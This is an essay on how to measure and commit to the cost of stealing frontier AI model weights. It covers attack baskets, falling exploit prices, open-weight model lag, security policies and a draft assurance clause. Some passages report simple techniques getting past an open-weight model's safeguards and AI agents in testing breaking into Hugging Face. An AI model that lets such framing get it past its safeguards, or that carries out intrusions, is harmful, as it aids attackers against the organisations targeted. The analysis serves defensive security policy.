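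Rodriguez and colleagues built the basket and a set of 50 tests, but not the index. They reported how many tests a model passed (Gemini 2.0 Flash, now long outdated, solved 11) but didn't price any of the seven attacks. Later measurements don't provide the index either. Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, but it tracks models' ability, not the cost of using them. ExploitBench comes closer because it records the cost of running each model on the same 41 flaws, but it covers only one item that a basket would contain.

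In a hypothetical example, a basket contains a single attack on an AI developer, and AI makes exploits 90 per cent cheaper in a year.

| Item | Price in the first year | Price a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for common products | $700,000 | $70,000 |
| Specialists' time | $1.5 million | $1.0 million |
| A bribe | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $2.5 million | $1.37 million |
| Index | 100 | 55 |

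The attack as a whole gets only 45 per cent cheaper, because exploits were a small part of its cost. Even if exploits became free, the index would still be 52.

But a fixed basket can also understate the fall. Suppose another path into the same developer needed $5 million worth of exploits and little else. Nobody would have chosen it in the first year, but a year later it costs about $500,000 and is the cheapest way in. The cost to compromise has then fallen by 80 per cent, while the index shows a fall of only 45 per cent. Consumer price indices have the same weakness, because shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper. An index for a developer would therefore have to reprice the paths that attackers have so far ignored. It would also need to give more weight to insiders and suppliers than Google's basket, which represents attacks in general.

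### The bugonomics argument

Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They argue that AI has made suspected flaws cheap, but that these are a different product from an exploit chain that works reliably and undetected on a well-defended target. They expect prices to fall for unchecked reports but hold up for finished chains. They also cite the security company VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited only about 1 per cent of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. Evidently, most attackers were not held back by a shortage of known flaws.

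Anthropic's results partly support them. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand runs it hadn't turned any into a working remote exploit. It also found a flaw in software that separates virtual machines, but couldn't exploit it. Carlini and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing defences that make an attack tedious from those that put up a hard barrier. AI does tedious work quickly, so the first kind may become much weaker. This affects any cost figure based on a red team's hours, since many of those hours may be tedious work that a model will soon do for a few dollars.

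Reliable exploits also seem to be getting cheaper. Cheng and colleagues describe a Chrome flaw whose known exploits worked only some of the time, and report that Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. The case that stealth will stay expensive is stronger, but only because nobody has published a comparable test. Rodriguez and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI had significant potential for evading detection, and that evaluators were neglecting the subject.

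One real intrusion suggests that AI can lower the cost of other parts of an attack besides exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers' time made up nine tenths of the cost of the invented red-team exercise, and the Hugging Face case suggests that models could do much of that work. We can't derive a price from the case, because an outsider would first need a model as capable as the one OpenAI was testing. The case is also weak evidence of how such agents would do against a company that guards frontier weights.

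### What defenders gain

The other half of the bugonomics argument is that cheap discovery helps defenders, who can search their own code first. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that the company aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even they would hesitate to waste them. Mozilla had never expected to eliminate exploits, but now hopes to do better than raise their price. Its Firefox 150 release fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla argues, as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, that AI "erodes the attacker’s long-term advantage by making all discoveries cheap".

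That may prove right in the long run, but GLM-5.3 compromised six later versions of Firefox within months. Mozilla publishes fixes to its code before users receive them, and the model used those fixes to find the flaws in the version people were still using. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, since the model's quickest attack took 12 hours.

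Pesoli and colleagues expect defenders to be limited by how many people can check vulnerabilities, fix them and release the fixes. In April, fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were fully fixed. By September, Anthropic's partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Until someone fixes a vulnerability and users install the fix, an attacker with a similar model may be able to find it too.

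### Whether exploit prices have fallen

If AI had made finished exploit chains cheap, brokers would presumably offer less for them. Crowdfense's top prices for iPhone and Android chains were the same in April 2026 as in 2024. Its top offer for Chrome fell from $3 million to $1.5 million, though the two offers may not be for the same product. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that same April, so the 2026 list could hardly reflect what the model can do.

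In July, Chris Canal still expected to pay many times more for a zero-day than it cost in computing for Mythos Preview to find flaws and write exploits. So far this fits the prediction that prices won't collapse, but it is one prospective buyer's estimate, made three months after the announcement. Few attackers could use a model of that class before August. Broker price lists from 2027 will be a much better test.

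### When cheaper attacks reach everyone else

Anthropic wouldn't have sold a criminal gang access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the model's price was irrelevant to the gang. For most attackers, the cost of an attack falls only when a comparable model becomes available without effective safeguards. This is usually an open-weight model, which its developer can't monitor or withdraw once people have downloaded it.

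Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both estimates are longer than the three-month lag in general ability that Raschka's figures show for the best open-weight model. Mythos Preview may be part of the reason, since Epoch AI found it to be about seven months ahead of the trend.

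In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available in six to twelve months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and in September Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models had already arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Ament and colleagues told the model that their project was a security exercise, and it refused none of their requests. An attacker who used a closed model would also have to pay for a jailbreak.

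Epoch AI's experiments support Anthropic's main point, although Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open-weight models as dangerous. Cheaper exploits don't seem to have caused a wave of successful attacks yet. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to data from Epoch AI indicating that cyber incidents have stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5, but such data leave out undetected intrusions.

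If a new closed model makes a defence cheap to beat, the developer has perhaps half a year to fix the problem before attackers can download a similar model. A state that has stolen a closed model, or built its own, won't have to wait.

### How quickly a barrier could fall

Suppose that an attack costs $10 million today and that the cost halves every year. This rate is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, since nobody has measured how fast the cost of a whole attack is falling. After *t* years the attack costs

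$10 million ÷ 2^t.

If a barrier costs $10 million to overcome and that cost halves every year, it will fall to $1 million in 3.3 years, or about 40 months. In RAND's terms, a barrier that would use up the whole budget of a state's OC4 operation would then be within a crime syndicate's budget. The same fall would take 20 months if the cost halved every six months, and 80 months if it halved every two years.

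At the assumed rate, an open-weight lag of six and a half months means that an attacker who relies on open-weight models pays about 46 per cent more than one with the best closed model (2 to the power of 6.5/12 is about 1.46). The first attacker's cost falls to $1 million after about 46 months instead of 40.

Not every part of the cost will fall like this. AI may do little to make bribes and physical access cheaper. If these account for $2 million of the $10 million, and only the other $8 million halves each year, the attack will still cost about $2.8 million after 40 months and will never cost less than $2 million. A developer that publishes a cost should therefore say how much of it is labour and exploits, and which AI models it assumes the attacker can use, so that readers can update the figure when a better model comes out.

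## How security commitments could be tied to a cost

An estimate of what it would cost to compromise a developer puts little pressure on that developer if it has never committed to a minimum figure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for handling the dangers of their most capable models. These policies cover security, but they tend to describe the attacker in words or by a RAND security level, so outsiders can't tell how low the cost of compromise would have to be to break the commitment.

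### What developers promise now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy that matches protections to what a model can do. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. It expects these protections to keep small teams from becoming much more dangerous by stealing a model, but makes no guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

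For more dangerous models, the policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Only the recommendations include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and they apply to models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, or that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone, because the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while others went ahead. Its own plan includes research into unusual ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic set target dates in September 2026 for its current projects.

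The policy's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with "millions of dollars available", but this describes a team that would use the model to make weapons, not the team that steals it. The team that steals it might have far more or far less money.

Security commitments and recommendations differ in which insiders they cover. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The industry recommendations for automated research go much further and cover malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive.

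In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo described two other companies' plans as of 2025. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2, as RAND defines it, does not stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI made no concrete security commitments, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their plans since. *Closing the AI Security Gap* still found OpenAI's details vague or missing in 2026, but credited the company with one unusual promise. OpenAI promised to apply extra safeguards during development to models that reach, or that it expects to reach, its "Critical" level of capability, even if it never releases them.

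The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which an industry task force published as a draft in March 2026, is the most explicit about the attacker. It adopts RAND's description of an OC5 operation, including its budget. The standard is a proposal, not a company's commitment, although security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it.

| Commitment or proposal | Attacker it should stop | RAND's budget for that attacker |
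|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, models that make biological or chemical terrorism more likely (as of 2025) | No concrete commitment | None |
| Google DeepMind, models that help cause mass casualties (as of 2025) | SL2: professional opportunists | Up to $10,000 |
| Anthropic's recommendation to the industry, models that help develop new weapons or automate research | Roughly SL4: standard operations by leading states | Up to $10 million |
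| *Closing the AI Security Gap*, proposed minimum for the riskiest internal models | OC4 or higher | Up to $10 million or more |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets in the table differ by a factor of up to 100,000. Even the two most demanding documents call for different security levels in the same situation. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for a company whose models can automate AI research, while the task force names a company approaching that point as a primary reason for SL5. In RAND's terms, SL4 corresponds to a $10 million attack and SL5 to a $1 billion attack. Phrases such as "roughly in line with" and "could plausibly thwart" also don't specify the attacker's chance of success.

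### What the law adds

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes two laws that now refer to these policies. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a policy that meets set criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their policies and to cover models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

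A regulator will struggle to show that a company has broken a vague security promise. If the company promises that stealing its model weights would cost at least a stated sum, the regulator could much more easily show that someone had stolen them for less. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep such a figure out of its security policy. A legislature could remove the advantage of vagueness by requiring every large developer to state one.

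### What reviewers found missing

The same review, by SaferAI, scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54 per cent. The scores cover written commitments, not whether companies keep them, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

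All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to measurable conditions. Most also used phrases that left them discretion, like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

SaferAI's reviewers would prefer policies built from pairs of thresholds, so that when a measure of danger reaches a certain level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level. The cost to compromise a developer could serve as the measure of protection. For example, a policy could require that once a model can do X, stealing its weights must cost at least Y.

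Anthropic's first policy was closer to this form. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current policy relies more on Anthropic making a strong argument that its models are safe. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "They decide what is a good argument." A personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could also revise the earlier commitments.

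Anthropic's recent delay of a model shows why an agreed measure would help. On 30 November 2026, the company announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to develop new protections (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January. The delay may well be wise, but Anthropic itself decides whether its progress is enough.

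### A precedent from product testing

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, already links assurance to the effort an attack takes. Evaluators score the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment an attack requires. The standard ties the total, called the "attack potential", to an assurance level.

Scoring avoids converting time and skill into one unit, which Olovsson and colleagues could not do in their student experiment. But adding up the points raises the same problem, because someone has to decide how many points of expertise are worth a month of work. The next table uses an invented scale from 0 to 4.

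| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider attacks the software | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Employee copies the weights | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Outsider attacks the software with a better AI model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The first two attacks get the same total, although a better AI model halves the cost of one and may not affect the other. Anyone who wants to update the rating needs all five scores. A total of 10 also doesn't show whether a crime syndicate could afford the attack.

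An AI developer can use the five factors in a security commitment without adding them up. It can fix the attackers' time, expertise, knowledge and initial access, and measure everything else in money.

### A model clause

A developer claiming SL3 might sign a clause like the following draft, which uses the budget and team size that RAND assumes for a crime syndicate.

> We claim that an outside team of ten experienced professionals with $1 million has no more than a 20 per cent chance of copying the weights of any model on the attached list within three months. The team starts with ordinary hacking infrastructure but no access to our systems, and may use any non-violent method, including bribery. Wages count towards the $1 million at the rates in the annex. A theft counts even if we detect it afterwards. Before we make or renew this claim, two teams that we do not choose will each try to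 copy a decoy, with three months and $1.4 million. Each team must first show that it succeeds at least nine times in ten on test networks with planted weaknesses. We will register every campaign with our auditor before it starts. The claim lapses after six months, or sooner if anyone releases a publicly downloadable AI model that is much better at hacking. If a tester or a real attacker succeeds for $1 million or less, we will suspend the claim and tell our auditor and regulator within three days. We will not put a more capable model on the affected systems until we have closed the path the intruder used and a new team has failed to get in. If two teams succeed within a year, we will withdraw the claim and publish a lower figure.

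The 20 per cent figure comes from reading "likely" in RAND's definition of SL3 as an 80 per cent chance, but a developer could choose another figure as long as it states it.

The testers get more than $1 million because attacks are getting cheaper. If the cost halves every year, as in the earlier example, an attack that costs $1.4 million today will cost about $1 million in six months. If a team succeeds for $1.2 million, that doesn't disprove the claim, but the developer learns that it will probably be false in about three months.

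The developer's bill depends on what it pays the testers. Ten people working full time for three months would work about 5,200 hours and cost $1.3 million at $250 an hour. In the annex, the same work might count as only $250,000, at $100,000 a year per person. That leaves each team $1.15 million for exploits, bribes and other access, though the developer would grant much of this instead of paying for it. Two campaigns every six months would cost the developer between $2.6 million and $4.9 million.

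The clause suspends the claim after one success but withdraws it only after two, because a single success doesn't prove the claim false. If each team has exactly a 20 per cent chance of success, as the clause allows, at least one of two teams will succeed 36 per cent of the time, but both will succeed only 4 per cent of the time. If each team's chance is 90 per cent, both will succeed 81 per cent of the time. Suspending the claim after one success is still reasonable, since the developer now knows of a path it has to close.

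Real attacks have to count as well as tests. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day it launched the model for selected partners. This would not have counted as a failure under the clause above, because the report describes people using the model, not copying its weights. A developer that wants to promise control over who uses its models needs a second clause with its own figure.

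Insiders also need separate treatment, because an employee acting alone may spend nothing. A developer could promise that no single person can copy the weights, so that copying them would take at least two people. In the earlier example of 50 employees, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one is untrustworthy and about a 26 per cent chance that at least two are, and those two would also have to find each other.

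### How much of an SL3 claim today's evidence can support

| Part of the clause | What the SL3 claim states | Support available now |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The weights of every listed model, including internal ones | Good, if an auditor can check the list and search for other copies |
| Attacker | Ten outside professionals | Good, because commercial red teams can generally imitate them |
| Budget | $1 million at fixed wage rates | Fair for labour and common exploits, poor for bribes and suppliers |
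| Chance of success | No more than 20 per cent | Weak |
| Period | Three months, in a claim that lasts six | Fair, but nobody has measured how fast the cost of a whole attack falls |
| Response to a success | Suspend, repair, retest | Entirely within the developer's power |

Listing every model is hard because a developer might overlook some internal ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* names several kinds, including versions without safeguards that researchers use for testing and models deliberately trained to misbehave. Some never go through the evaluations that would trigger stronger security. They may be more useful to a thief than the public version, and the essay recommends that developers protect them better.

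The chance that a campaign succeeds is the weakest part of the estimate. At 95 per cent confidence, two failed campaigns rule out only chances above 78 per cent. The test networks help a good deal. If the teams beat weak companies nine times in ten, and the auditor starts with even odds that the developer is that weak, two independent failures reduce the probability that it is weak to between 1 and 2 per cent. If both teams would miss the same flaws, that probability falls only to about 10 per cent.

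But a developer can be weaker than it claims without being that weak. If each team has a 40 per cent chance of getting in, which is twice the risk the developer has promised, both teams will still fail 36 per cent of the time and the developer will pass. Two failed campaigns can therefore support the claim that a syndicate would not find the developer easy to rob, but it would still take 14 to support the 20 per cent figure without further assumptions.

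A developer could reasonably sign the clause anyway, as a promise about what it will do if someone proves it wrong. It should then describe the 20 per cent as its own estimate and publish the number of campaigns that estimate is based on.

### Outcomes or measures

The clause states an outcome and lets the developer decide how to achieve it. Most security standards list measures instead. The SL5 Standard, for instance, adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency.

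Lists have advantages. An inspector can check today whether a company has two locked doors or requires two people to approve access. Engineers also need to know what to build, and some of it takes years, so a company that waits for a failed test before ordering a secure data centre will get one too late. For this reason, the task force concentrated its first draft on buildings, hardware and staff.

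Some measures support an outcome directly. For example, the standard requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second, an intruder who controls every computer inside would need about 185 days to send the weights out. This bound doesn't depend on how good the intruder is or what exploits cost. It assumes that there is no other way out, and the limit doesn't protect algorithmic insights.

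A list of security measures is weakest when conditions change or when it omits something. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that new methods of attack can make old protections inadequate even if the model stays the same. A company could satisfy every item on a list from 2024 while the cost of stealing from it fell by half each year. A commitment defined by that cost would make the company responsible for the decline.

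Developers can set themselves measurable outcomes. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for its internal testers, who look for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal concerned jailbreaks, where attempts are cheap, and Anthropic judged the result itself. But the goal had a deadline and a comparison that Anthropic could have failed, and a commitment about theft could include both of these features.

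Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. For AI developers, their strictest option combines listed measures with required outcomes, including protection against states. Combining the two seems right, but the balance between them should depend on the attacker. Up to SL3, testers can imitate the attacker well enough for a regulator to rely mainly on the required outcome. At SL5 they can't, so the regulator has to rely mainly on the listed measures and on tests of individual ones.

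### How a developer could game the figure

A developer could meet a cost target without becoming more secure, most easily by changing the prices used to calculate the cost. The hypothetical red-team exercise cost $800,000, of which $720,000 paid for testers at $250 an hour. With testers who charge $500 an hour, the same attack would have cost $1.52 million, and the developer could have announced that stealing from it costs more than $1 million. The clause prevents this by counting wages at fixed rates.

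Selective reporting is harder to detect. Suppose red teams succeed against a developer half the time. If the developer secretly commissions five campaigns, there is an 81 per cent chance that at least two will fail, and it can publish two failed campaigns and withhold the rest. The clause therefore requires the developer to register every campaign before it starts and to publish the number registered along with the results. Without that number, the register would be of little use to outsiders.

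A developer could also strengthen only what the testers will examine. If they always attack through the software, the developer has an incentive to spend its whole security budget there and ignore suppliers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should choose their own methods and criteria, and be able to change the scope in response to what they find. An auditor measuring the cost of compromise could choose where each attack campaign starts and tell the developer afterwards.

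A single cost estimate can miss the weakest path, because a test finds only the cheapest attack that somebody tried. A developer should give its auditor a separate estimate for each of RAND's nine categories of attack, from stolen passwords to bribery, and mark those that nobody has tested. It should publish the lowest of these estimates and state next to it how many categories are untested.

### What publication gives away

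Developers can fairly object that a published figure helps attackers choose a victim. Anthropic removes some passages from the public version of its safety plans, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. A cost figure reveals less than a description of the defences, but if one company published $400,000 and its rival $4 million, a gang could still see which was cheaper to attack.

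The model clause reduces this problem by stating a threshold, since a gang with $3 million learns much less from "more than $1 million" than from "$1.3 million". The attack paths can stay secret. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies publish a shortened or redacted audit report and give the full one to their boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

Suspending a claim is more awkward, because announcing the suspension at once would reveal to every attacker that someone has just found a way in. The clause therefore requires the developer to tell only the auditor and the regulator within three days. The developer could delay the public announcement until it has closed the attack path, with a limit of perhaps 60 days so that it can't conceal the failure indefinitely. The drawback is that, until the announcement, the public would be relying on a claim that the developer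 knows is doubtful.

Publication probably makes little difference to the most capable states. They can study a developer for years and are likely to trust their own estimate more than a press release.

### Who would check

Anthropic's current policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, Anthropic will pay a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. It will also have outsiders review the reports it publishes on the risks of its models. It must do this when its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or when a report covers models that can automate AI research and omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income shouldn't come entirely from Anthropic and similar companies.

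These rules for choosing reviewers are sensible, and a cost clause could apply them to red teams. Red teams would find them harder to satisfy, because a firm that specialises in attacking AI developers has few other customers. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and new ways of paying auditors. In the simplest version of such a payment scheme, developers would pay into a common fund and a third party would assign the teams.

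Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves, not how secure the company is. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

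A cost clause needs at least AAL-2. An auditor who has to take the developer's word for where the weights are, or for whether the guards knew a test was coming, can conclude little from the result. Even at AAL-2, a developer determined to hide a poorly protected copy of the weights might succeed.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could make it harder for a developer to hide things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with some, and proposes a law that would include them alongside testing and auditing. But they would also be additional insiders. If 50 employees can copy the weights and each is 98 per cent likely to be trustworthy, the chance of at least one bad actor is 64 per cent. Giving five equally trustworthy evaluators the same access would raise it to 67 per cent. Evaluators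 can check an inventory without being able to copy the weights, so a developer shouldn't give them that access.

Governments are the other candidates. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of running such a system.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that a government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval of developers that sell to the US government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
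| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements. The strictest system would include government penetration tests and penalties that increase with repeated failures, up to suspending a company's operations. Any of the four systems could include a cost clause, but a developer that can leave at any time will be tempted to leave after a bad result.

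### Whether anyone can reach SL5, or prove it

The task force behind the SL5 Standard wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It aims for companies to be ready to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo also argues for preparing the option early, but doubts that companies can do it alone. Nevo thinks no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Building facilities that can would take tens of billions of dollars and, most likely, government support.

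The draft standard leaves several large problems open. Its developers don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's powers. They don't know how to detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has tampered with, and they consider today's defences insufficient. They are unsure whether encryption can protect long-distance links between data centres from a state. If it can't, companies would have to move large amounts of data between sites on physical disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

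Measures strong enough for SL5 may slow research so much that no company would adopt them unless its competitors did too. Nevo argues that the market won't provide enough security because of this competition and because a developer suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. Whether developers can reach SL5 therefore depends as much on governments and competitors as on engineering.

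Proving that a company has reached SL5 is harder still. A single test with the full OC5 budget would cost $1 billion, a small part of the tens of billions Nevo expects the facilities to cost, so money may not be the main obstacle. The test would also need up to 1,000 elite specialists, who mostly work for the intelligence agencies of a few countries.

Nevo therefore proposes that American agencies, including the NSA and the CIA, attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception. These attacks would be far more realistic than anything a commercial firm offers, though much smaller than an OC5 operation. The agencies would also learn how to get into the companies' systems. Even if a developer accepted that from its own government, its foreign customers might not.

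A $1 billion figure in an SL5 clause would be misleading, because no conceivable series of tests could support it. A developer can honestly make a narrower promise by stating which measures it has in place, giving the test results for each, and publishing calculations such as the 185-day figure where a physical limit allows them. It can add a cost clause for the OC3 attackers that testers can imitate, and for OC4 attackers if a government team takes part.

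Another way to narrow the gap is to reduce the number of states that would attack. Anthropic recommends that the level of security depend on the strongest plausible attackers that "are not bound by" a credible agreement on AI safety. If the most capable states joined such an agreement and kept their word, a developer might need to withstand a $10 million operation instead of a $1 billion one. But it would then rely on foreign governments' promises, which are even harder to test than its own security.
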